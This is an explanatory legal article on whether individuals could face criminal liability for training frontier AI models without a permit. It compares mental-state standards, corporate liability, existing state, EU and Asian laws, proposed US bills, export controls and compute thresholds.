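# Personal criminal liability for training AI models without a permit

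## What a crime of training without a permit consists of

Some bills and model laws would make it a crime for a person to train a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model without a permit. This is a licensing crime, an old type of offence in which an act that may otherwise be lawful and even useful is criminal when done without a licence, as with practising medicine or dealing in firearms. Some proposals include prison terms. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026. It was still in committee that autumn, when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The laws in force on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, rely mainly on penalties against companies.

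### One training run, several possible defendants

A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does with an input. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. Suppose a law requires developers to hold a permit, meaning official permission, before they begin any run above 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

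Suppose a company rents 50,000 chips to train a model and never obtains a permit. Each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second but in practice achieves 40 per cent of that, so together they perform 2 × 10^19 a second. At that rate, the training run reaches 10^26 FLOP after five million seconds, on the 58th day. The company has planned for 90 days and about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In the third month, the regulator finds out and refers the case to a prosecutor.

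The prosecutor has to decide whom to charge. Possible defendants include the chief executive who approved the budget, the head of research who chose the size of the model, the engineer who started the run, and the compliance lawyer who was responsible for applying for permits. The company could also be charged, because criminal law generally treats it as a person.

### Duty, act and grade

Criminal liability depends first on who owes the duty to hold a permit. If the law places that duty on "the developer" and defines the developer as the company, the engineer has broken no duty of his own. A prosecutor can charge him only with helping the company break its duty.

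Drafters can close that gap with a definition. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, defines a "person" as an individual or an entity. It defines a developer as a person who trains or otherwise creates a covered model, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". Under this wording, an engineer who launches a run could personally count as a developer. However, the bill imposes testing and security duties on developers and does not require them to hold a permit.

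The law must define the prohibited act equally carefully. If it forbids starting a run that will exceed the limit, the crime is complete on the first day, when the engineer starts the run. If it instead forbids training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the crime is not complete until the 58th day, and a company that stops on the 57th has at most attempted it. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the same chips would exceed it on the sixth day.

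A crime also has a grade and a sentence. In US law, a felony is a crime punishable by more than one year in prison, and a misdemeanour is punishable by one year or less. The grade depends on the longest sentence the statute allows, not the one the judge imposes, so a defendant who receives probation for a felony still has a felony record. People with a felony record lose the right to vote in many states, at least for a time, and they can also lose a professional licence. Federal law sorts felonies into five classes, but the maximum number of years is more informative than the class, partly because maximums of 10 and 20 years both fall into Class C.

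### What the defendant knew

Most serious crimes also have a mental element, which is what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded. The main grades are easiest to compare when applied to the same training run.

A chief executive acts knowingly if she has read the engineers' forecast of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, knows that the company holds no permit, and orders the run to begin. She usually needs to know only these facts. Ignorance of the permit law would not ordinarily be a defence unless the statute used a stricter word, such as "wilfully", which courts often read as requiring her to know that she was breaking the law.

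A head of research is reckless if he hears from a colleague that a training run will probably exceed the limit and that nobody has seen a permit, but goes ahead without asking because asking might delay the launch. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, describes recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He fits this description because he knew the run might be unlawful and went ahead anyway, even though he did not know that it was.

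A planner is **negligent** if she estimates the size of the run from the speed of the company's old chips, forgetting that the new ones are three times as fast. She doesn't notice the danger, but a reasonable person in her job would have. Criminal statutes usually require a worse lapse than a civil suit for damages does.

Under **strict liability**, the prosecutor has to prove only that the run exceeded the limit and that there was no permit. Suppose a company tests its metering software, has an outside engineer check it, and stops the run when the meter shows 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but a hidden fault has halved the count and the run has already exceeded the limit. The court would convict even though nobody was careless. Legislatures mostly use this rule for regulatory offences with light penalties. When a statute carries a long prison term and does not specify a mental element, American courts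 usually presume that the legislature meant to require one.

The mental state that the statute requires therefore determines which of these people the prosecutor can charge. The U.S. Senate bill allows prison only for those who act "knowingly". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to certain people who violate it "recklessly", according to Tom's Guide. Under that standard, the head of research is at as much risk of prosecution as the chief executive who gave the order.

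### How a company and its staff can both be guilty

A company can think and act only through people, so its guilt has to come from them. In US federal law, a company generally commits a crime when an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this reasoning in 1909, in a case about illegal rebates that a railway's staff had granted to a shipper. The employee need not be senior, and the company can be guilty even if its internal rules forbade the conduct. English law was narrower for a long time, and for most crimes with a mental element it required guilt in someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind".

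The US rule makes the company easier to convict than any one of its staff. Suppose the engineer knows how large the run is but believes there is a permit, while the compliance lawyer knows there is no permit but believes the run is small. Neither has the knowledge that a knowing offence requires. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court held that a jury could combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the company. Under that approach, the company can be guilty even if no individual is, but other courts have hesitated to follow it.

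A company's conviction does not automatically make its staff guilty. The prosecutor must prove a case against each person, and can charge both the company and its staff for the same training run. The engineer carried out the run himself, so his guilt depends on what he knew. The chief executive did not carry out the run, but someone who orders a crime or knowingly helps another person commit it is normally as guilty as the person who carries it out. For some offences against public health and safety, the US responsible corporate officer doctrine allows a court to convict a manager who had the power to prevent the offence, even if the manager took no part in it.

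### Civil and criminal penalties

The prosecutor may also decide not to charge anyone with a crime. A civil penalty is a sum that a regulator or court imposes without a criminal conviction. In US law, the government normally has to show only that the breach more likely than not occurred, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil penalty brings no prison sentence for the breach itself and no criminal record.

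One statute can contain both kinds of penalty, as the U.S. Senate bill does. Its criminal clause provides for up to 10 years in prison, but only for knowingly deploying a model that the government has prohibited. Its civil clause provides for a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply with any provision of the act or its regulations, and it does not mention what the offender knew. The planner with the wrong chip speeds could expose her employer to that fine if her mistake led it to fail to meet a testing requirement.

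The word "person" covers companies in both the civil and criminal clauses, but only a human being can serve the prison sentence in the criminal one. A court that convicted a company would have to rely on the fines in general federal sentencing law. The choice between civil and criminal enforcement therefore largely determines whether a company pays or an individual goes to prison.

### Unlicensed training, forbidden deployment and banned systems

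News reports on AI bills often describe several separate offences as one. The offence in the case above is *training without a permit*. A person commits it even if the model is not dangerous and nobody outside the company ever uses it. The prosecutor has to prove the size of the training run and the absence of a permit. The same run would have been lawful with a permit obtained in time.

*Forbidden deployment* concerns a later stage, when someone makes a trained model available for use. The U.S. Senate bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the model outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing it as open source. Under this definition, a company that keeps the model on its own machines and lets only its own researchers use it has not deployed it.

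Under the bill, anyone who wants to deploy a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and meets certain other criteria must first test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer must then notify a new office in the Department of Commerce and send it the results. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days, and the official in charge may prohibit deployment if the developer has not reduced those risks enough. The developer can ask for a second review and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only someone who knowingly deploys the model despite a prohibition risks prison.

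Under that bill, the company with the 90-day run has committed no crime, because training needs no permit. A prohibition can follow only from a review, and the first review happens only if the developer gives notice. A developer who releases a model without telling anyone therefore breaks the duty to notify and faces the daily fine, but escapes the criminal clause, which applies only to those who defy a prohibition. A law that made it a crime to deploy without approval would cover that developer.

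No one can get a permit for a *banned system*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit building or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions depend on what the system can do. An engineer can calculate the FLOP of a run beforehand from the number of chips and days, as in the opening case, but may have to test the finished model to learn what it can do. This makes the mental element harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that the accused knew the finished system would have the forbidden abilities, or consciously took that risk.

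The same bill contains all of these prohibitions and a pause, which explains some of the confusion. The pause would cover systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train and would last until a new federal department has its staff and rules. After that, Stan writes, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems. The pause would work as a temporary ban, because no one could obtain permission until it ended. For the period afterwards, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the permission as federal approval before deployment. These accounts are compatible, but they put the permission at different stages, so someone who read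 only one could easily mistake which act the bill would punish.

Other coverage also fails to distinguish people from entities as defendants. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports that "entities/developers" who violate the pause or the ban face up to 20 years in prison, although an entity cannot be imprisoned. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, distinguish the two in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which proposes prison for persons and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for entities.

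## What the law in force punishes, and whom

The company in the opening case could start its training run today without any government's permission. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom do not require a permit to begin a large training run, so nobody there commits a crime by lacking one. US federal law has no general permit requirement either, although a narrow export rule covers training for certain foreign weapons and military intelligence uses.

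Most existing laws require companies to publish, register or report, and impose civil penalties on those that don't. Individuals risk prison mainly for other acts, such as sending chips or controlled technology abroad without a licence.

### Three US states that fine large developers

California was the first state to legislate, when its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. New York followed with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators rewrote in 2026 to follow California's model. Illinois became the third state in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Only California's law already applies. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois' main duties don't begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins,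 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

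The penalty clause in California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own framework

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but this clause sets no penalty if they don't. The act's provisions on individual employees protect them by barring developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks who report a danger or a breach.

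Starting a training run is not on that list. A company could still be penalized if its published framework promised not to begin training above a certain size before improving its security, and it went ahead anyway. The penalty would be for breaking the promise, so a company that had made no such promise would face no penalty for the same run.

New York and Illinois also cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but raise the cap to $3 million for later ones. That is only 0.6 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large". The Illinois General Assembly also made it a violation for a developer not to have its compliance independently audited each year.

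### Registration without permission

New York and Illinois have a separate rule that looks more like a permit. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Developing a model would ordinarily include training it, so a large frontier developer that trained one without filing would break the law.

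However, the statement only has to identify the developer, its addresses, its main owners and contacts for officials. The developer doesn't need the state's approval for the training run, and the registration clauses do not let the regulator reject a filing because the planned model is too dangerous.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day in both states. For the 90-day run in the opening case, that comes to $90,000. It might be less in New York, because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the company's model doesn't pass that threshold until the 58th day. If the penalty ran only from that day, the company would owe $33,000. By comparison, renting 50,000 chips for 90 days at $2.50 an hour each would cost $270 million.

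The company, not the engineer, probably has to pay the penalty for developing a model without the required filing, though the wording leaves some doubt. Only a large frontier developer has to file a statement, and New York counts the penalty for each day that "the entity" fails to do so. But the penalty provisions in both registration clauses begin with "any person" who develops a model without filing, and New York defines "person" to include an individual. An engineer develops a model in the everyday sense. Even if a court held an engineer liable under these provisions, the engineer would owe only a civil penalty.

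### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes much larger fines but doesn't require a permit for training either. It generally doesn't cover research and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Before then, however, a provider may have to notify the European Commission about a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the act presumes poses a systemic risk. The provider must do so within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The company in the opening case knows from its plans that it will pass 10^25, and does so on the sixth day, so it may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. It doesn't have to wait for an answer.

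Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The fines apply to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the act, withholds information, denies the Commission access to a model for evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission has to show at least negligence, whereas California's clause doesn't mention the developer's state of mind for a failure to publish or report.

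Article 99 covers AI systems more broadly and leaves enforcement mainly to the member states. Its highest fines, of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, are for practices that the act bans, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent, and giving authorities false or misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For larger companies, the higher figure always applies. The bans concern selling, supplying or using a system, so the highest fines don't apply to training.

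The act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, so a lone developer who put a model on the market under his own name could be fined. An employee who trains a model for a company is not the model's provider. Neither article creates a prison sentence.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China controls the public release of generative AI. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials test models during this process, so it works much like a licence to launch a service. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. They refer to other statutes for penalties, some of which punish individuals as well. The Personal Information Protection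 Law, for instance, allows fines of up to 1 million yuan on the managers directly responsible for a serious breach.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It allows administrative fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failures such as not telling users they are dealing with AI or not obeying an order to correct a breach. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before collecting these fines. The UK has no statute on frontier models but has proposed a criminal offence for one kind of AI tool, described below.

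### The FRONTIER Act and the crime of defying a stop order

The main federal bill in the style of the state laws is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

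The bill defines a frontier developer as "an entity", which rules out the argument that an engineer could be one. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. At the rental price assumed above, the company in the opening example would need nearly four such runs in three years to count as large.

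A frontier developer of any size that breaks the bill's transparency and reporting duties would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each additional day would count as a new violation. A very large developer would face the same maximum for failing to hire an outside organisation to assess its safety measures, or for obstructing that organisation's work. The bill would require these assessors, but not the company training the model, to have a federal licence.

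Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement, much as in New York, before developing a frontier model. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $900,000 for 90 days.

The bill contains one crime that individuals could commit. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a frontier developer's work on a model if that work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", including a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people from certain kinds of incident. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or wilfully directed or induced someone else to do so, could receive up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

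The Secretary would normally act in two steps, starting with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the company a chance to respond and correct the problem, unless there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.

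Suppose that on the 70th day of its run, the company receives a provisional order to stop. The chief executive and the engineer both read it, but the chief executive tells the engineer to continue, and the engineer does. Both could face prosecution, because the order binds the company and anyone who knows of it and acts together with the company. It would not bind a technician who kept the chips running without knowing of it. If the run continued through the 90th day, the company could also owe a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each of the 21 days, or up to $210 million in total.

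Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, training an AI model is lawful until the government identifies a danger and orders the training to stop, whereas a permit law prohibits training without prior approval. A stop order also makes it easier to prove that a defendant acted knowingly, since the prosecutor can show when the order arrived and who read it.

Defendants would have limited room to argue that the order itself was wrong. Violating a provisional order would be a crime, but until a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. The bill also bars anyone from contesting the validity of a final order in an enforcement action. Whether that rule would bind a defendant facing prison is open to dispute. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for violating wartime price controls even though the defendants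 could not challenge the controls at their trial. They had, however, been able to challenge them earlier in a special court.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. Saxena reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office has said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bar also covers outside checks on whether a developer has obtained an "approval" as a condition of training. A state that created a training permit based on independent safety assessments might therefore be unable to enforce it.

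### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The federal government has already used another law to restrict particular models. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and the public lost access to them. Export controls require a licence to send a controlled item or technology abroad. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company offering a model over the internet cannot easily confirm every user's nationality, which may be why the export controls ended access for everyone.

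The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that such actions amount to licensing in practice. Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that disclaimed any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. By August the administration had reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for frontier models but had not published it.

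The think tank argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could not treat a request from the same government as optional. This is a plausible reading of the timing, but OpenAI's compliance doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. Although the Center for American Progress is a critic of the administration, it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main complaint is that officials acted in secret, without clear authority from Congress and with few safeguards against abuse.

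Even if export controls count as licensing, they apply to the release of technology. An engineer would not violate them merely by training a new model on computers in the US, but he could commit a serious crime if he then gave a foreign customer controlled technology without the required licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an individual who wilfully violates the controls, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Companies can also face the criminal fine, and the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving that a violation was wilful.

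One export rule does reach training. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Americans may need a licence to help train a model for a party headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An engineer who wilfully did this work without a licence could face the 20-year maximum. This is the closest existing US rule to a personal crime of training without a permit, but it depends on the customer and the intended use, so it doesn't cover training an ordinary commercial product, whatever the size of the run.

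The FRONTIER Act would limit the use of export controls in a case like Anthropic's. The executive branch could restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. An export control based on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court.

### Prosecutions for sending AI chips abroad

Individuals have already faced charges under these controls, in cases about chips rather than models. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China without the required licences. The charge carried a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

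In another case, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department announced the plea in December 2025 and said Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. His company, Hao Global, also pleaded guilty. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the company faced a fine and probation.

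In Hsu's case, prosecutors pursued both a company and the person who ran it for the same conduct, as they could with an unlicensed training run. But chip exporters commit their crime when they ship the goods or falsify the paperwork, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. Prosecutors can rely on invoices, customs declarations and shipping records. Engineers abroad who later train a model on the chips are not guilty of unlicensed training under US law, though they could be charged if they joined the scheme to obtain the chips.

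### The former duty to report large training runs

From 2023 to early 2025, the federal government required information about training itself. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

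The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information about industries important to national defence. A person who wilfully fails to provide required information commits a misdemeanour and can receive up to one year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The act defines "person" to include individuals.

Wilful failure to report could be a crime for an individual, although the executive order placed the duty to report on companies. An executive who knew that the government had demanded a report and deliberately had the company withhold it could be prosecuted for helping the company commit the offence. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against an engineer who ran the training but had nothing to do with the report. A company that had filed its report did not have to wait for approval to train.

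President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report under it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never issued a final version. The penalty clause remains in the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it again. A company that voluntarily sends information to a federal agency still has to be truthful, because a separate federal statute punishes knowing and wilful false statements on material matters with up to five years in prison.

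### Offences of making a particular kind of tool

Some legislatures have made it a crime to create certain AI tools. The UK government proposed such an offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program or other thing made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse.

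The offence can cover training, because someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model on abusive pictures adapts it to make such pictures. The size of the training run makes no difference, so one person with a single computer could commit the offence. A general-purpose model does not become illegal merely because a user misuses it, since the prosecutor has to show that the tool was made or adapted for the prohibited purpose.

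A blanket offence of this kind can obstruct safety work, since researchers may need to test whether a model can produce the forbidden images. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out such tests. It would not create a way to license an abuse-image generator for ordinary use.

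In the United States, Tennessee similarly made it a felony in 2025 to knowingly produce, distribute or possess software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These offences show that the law can punish an individual for building a model before anyone has used it. But forbidding a tool with one criminal purpose is easier than requiring a permit to train a frontier model, which has many lawful uses.

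### The penalties compared

| Law | Act punished | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (AGORA) | Failing to publish or report, making false statements, breaking its own framework | Large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York State Legislature), from 2027 | Similar failures | Large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
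| Illinois SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly), phased in from 2027 | Similar failures, or having no independent audit | Large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| New York and Illinois registration rules, from 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a filed statement | In substance, the large frontier developer | $1,000 a day, plus fees owed |
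| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Using or supplying AI for a banned practice | Company or individual responsible | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking duties on general-purpose models intentionally or negligently | Provider of the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Failing to notify users or obey a corrective order | AI business | 30 million won |
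| FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives), pending | Breaking transparency and reporting duties | Frontier developer | $1 million per violation, counted daily |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a filed statement | Large frontier developer | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Wilfully violating an emergency order | Company or individual | 10 years in prison for an individual; $1 million fine per violation |
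| Export Control Reform Act | Wilfully exporting or assisting without a required licence | Company or individual | 20 years in prison for an individual; $1 million fine |
| Defense Production Act, AI reporting duty revoked in 2025 | Wilfully failing to provide required information | Company or individual | 1 year in prison for an individual; $10,000 fine |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator | Company or individual | 5 years in prison for an individual |

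## When a training run needs a permit, and how clearly a law can say so

Jailing the engineer in the opening case for lacking a permit would be hard to justify unless he could have known, before he started the run, that he needed one. Legislators have tried to identify the models that matter by the computation used to train them, the money their developers spend, and what the models can do. A threshold set in operations or dollars is easier to apply in advance than a test of abilities, but it tracks danger less closely and may miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one.

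### Counting operations

Engineers usually estimate the size of a run as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

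6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This run is more than six times a threshold of 10^24 and about a sixteenth of a threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to train the same model on about 238 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both this formula, for many language models, and the chip-based method used in the opening case. The Commission expects a developer to estimate the total before the main run begins and to keep checking it afterwards if the estimate is below the threshold.

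Deciding which operations count is harder. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice text for the new one, most of which the company discards. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private practice text, including the discarded part, so its total is 1.1 × 10^26. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Writing practice text is arguably none of these, which would leave the total at 9 × 10^25. With a permit threshold of 10^26, the company would need a permit under the Commission's method but perhaps not under the bill's.

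Estimates can also be wrong. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent either way, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^25 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^26. That tolerance suits a duty to notify a regulator. A criminal law would need a rule for honest estimates that turn out too low, either in the mental element or as a margin above the threshold.

The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to danger. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026) cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the formula above, cutting the tokens to a sixth would reduce a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25. The paper also discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and obtains similar abilities with far less computation. The Commission doesn't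 count the computation used to train the existing model toward the new model's total.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn nonetheless want a clear line, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. They note that the US Treasury prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the data is mainly biological sequences. Investors who wilfully break this rule can go to prison, so a FLOP threshold already helps define a federal crime.

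### Counting money

A test based on spending can spare universities and small companies, which rarely have hundreds of millions of dollars for one model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set thresholds for both spending and computation. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to develop.

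The weakness of a cost threshold is that prices change. At the speed and rental price assumed in the opening case, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $174 million. If the rental price halves, the same run costs $87 million and falls outside the bill, although the model is just as capable. The final text of SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by valuing the computation at average cloud prices when training began, so later price changes would not alter the model's status.

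A developer's total spending is harder for an engineer to judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the three-year total is recalculated on the first day of each month and includes what affiliated companies spend on training, security and evaluation. The engineer who starts the run probably doesn't know the figure, though the finance department may. Spending therefore works better as a basis for exempting the company than as a fact an employee must know to avoid prison.

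### Testing what a model can do

Lawmakers use capability as a test because a small model that can help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous than a large one that can't. But a capability threshold can change over time. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this is not a fixed level. A developer may not know when planning a model whether it will meet that definition, because the answer depends partly on how capable other developers' models are by the time training ends.

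The EU handles this uncertainty by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. The developer may argue otherwise, but it must supply the evidence, such as forecasts or benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission must give reasons for its decision. An American prosecutor could not simply rely on such a presumption, because the Constitution requires the government to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

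A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, makes capability easier to measure, but a model's score depends on the test conditions. A model that answers 76 per cent of the questions unaided might answer 84 per cent with a search tool and several attempts. A law that set a limit of 80 per cent would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the person responsible for the test.

### The tiers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill

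The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, combined computation and capability in its *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024). The bill would have created a federal agency to administer these tiers, with criminal penalties for some breaches:

| Level of concern | What puts a system there | What the developer must do |
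|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10^24 FLOP in its final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | 10^24 FLOP or more, unless it qualifies for a higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report at 80 per cent on any listed benchmark |
| High | An ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
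| Extremely high | A definition that the agency must write within 12 months | Meet further requirements, with those for deployment due within 30 months |

The model with 70 billion parameters would start at medium concern. Its developer would have to register who was training it, where and why, the most computation they would use, and the final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found it odd to require the scores before training had begun.

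Of the four permits for high-concern systems, the hardware permit covers a particular collection of chips, so the company in the opening case would probably need a new one if it added 10,000 chips halfway through. The training permit covers one system, the weights permit one set of weights, and the deployment permit one final version and a described group of users. Panels of three officials, chosen at random, would decide applications within 60 days. For specialised systems such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, developers could use a form less than two pages long.

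The Center for AI Policy (2025) narrowed its approach in the *Responsible AI Act of 2025*. The revision exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who build narrow AI with limited applications. All other developers must have independent auditors certify their safeguards before a federal office will issue a deployment permit.

At the prices in the opening case, $1 billion buys about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 600 times the 2024 bill's threshold for registration. The company in that case spends $270 million on its run, so it would be exempt unless its other training brought its total spending above $1 billion. The drafters would still have to specify whether the $1 billion covers one model, one year or everything the developer has ever trained.

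### Hard cases near the line

A model may cross a capability line during training. Suppose a medium-concern model becomes high-concern at 80 per cent on a listed benchmark, and it scores 74 per cent on day 30 and 86 per cent on day 60. It probably passed 80 per cent between the tests. If the crime is training a high-concern system without a permit, the company may have been committing it for weeks before anyone could know. A drafter can avoid this by starting the duty to stop when the developer receives the test result, so that an engineer who continues after reading the 86 per cent score cannot claim ignorance.

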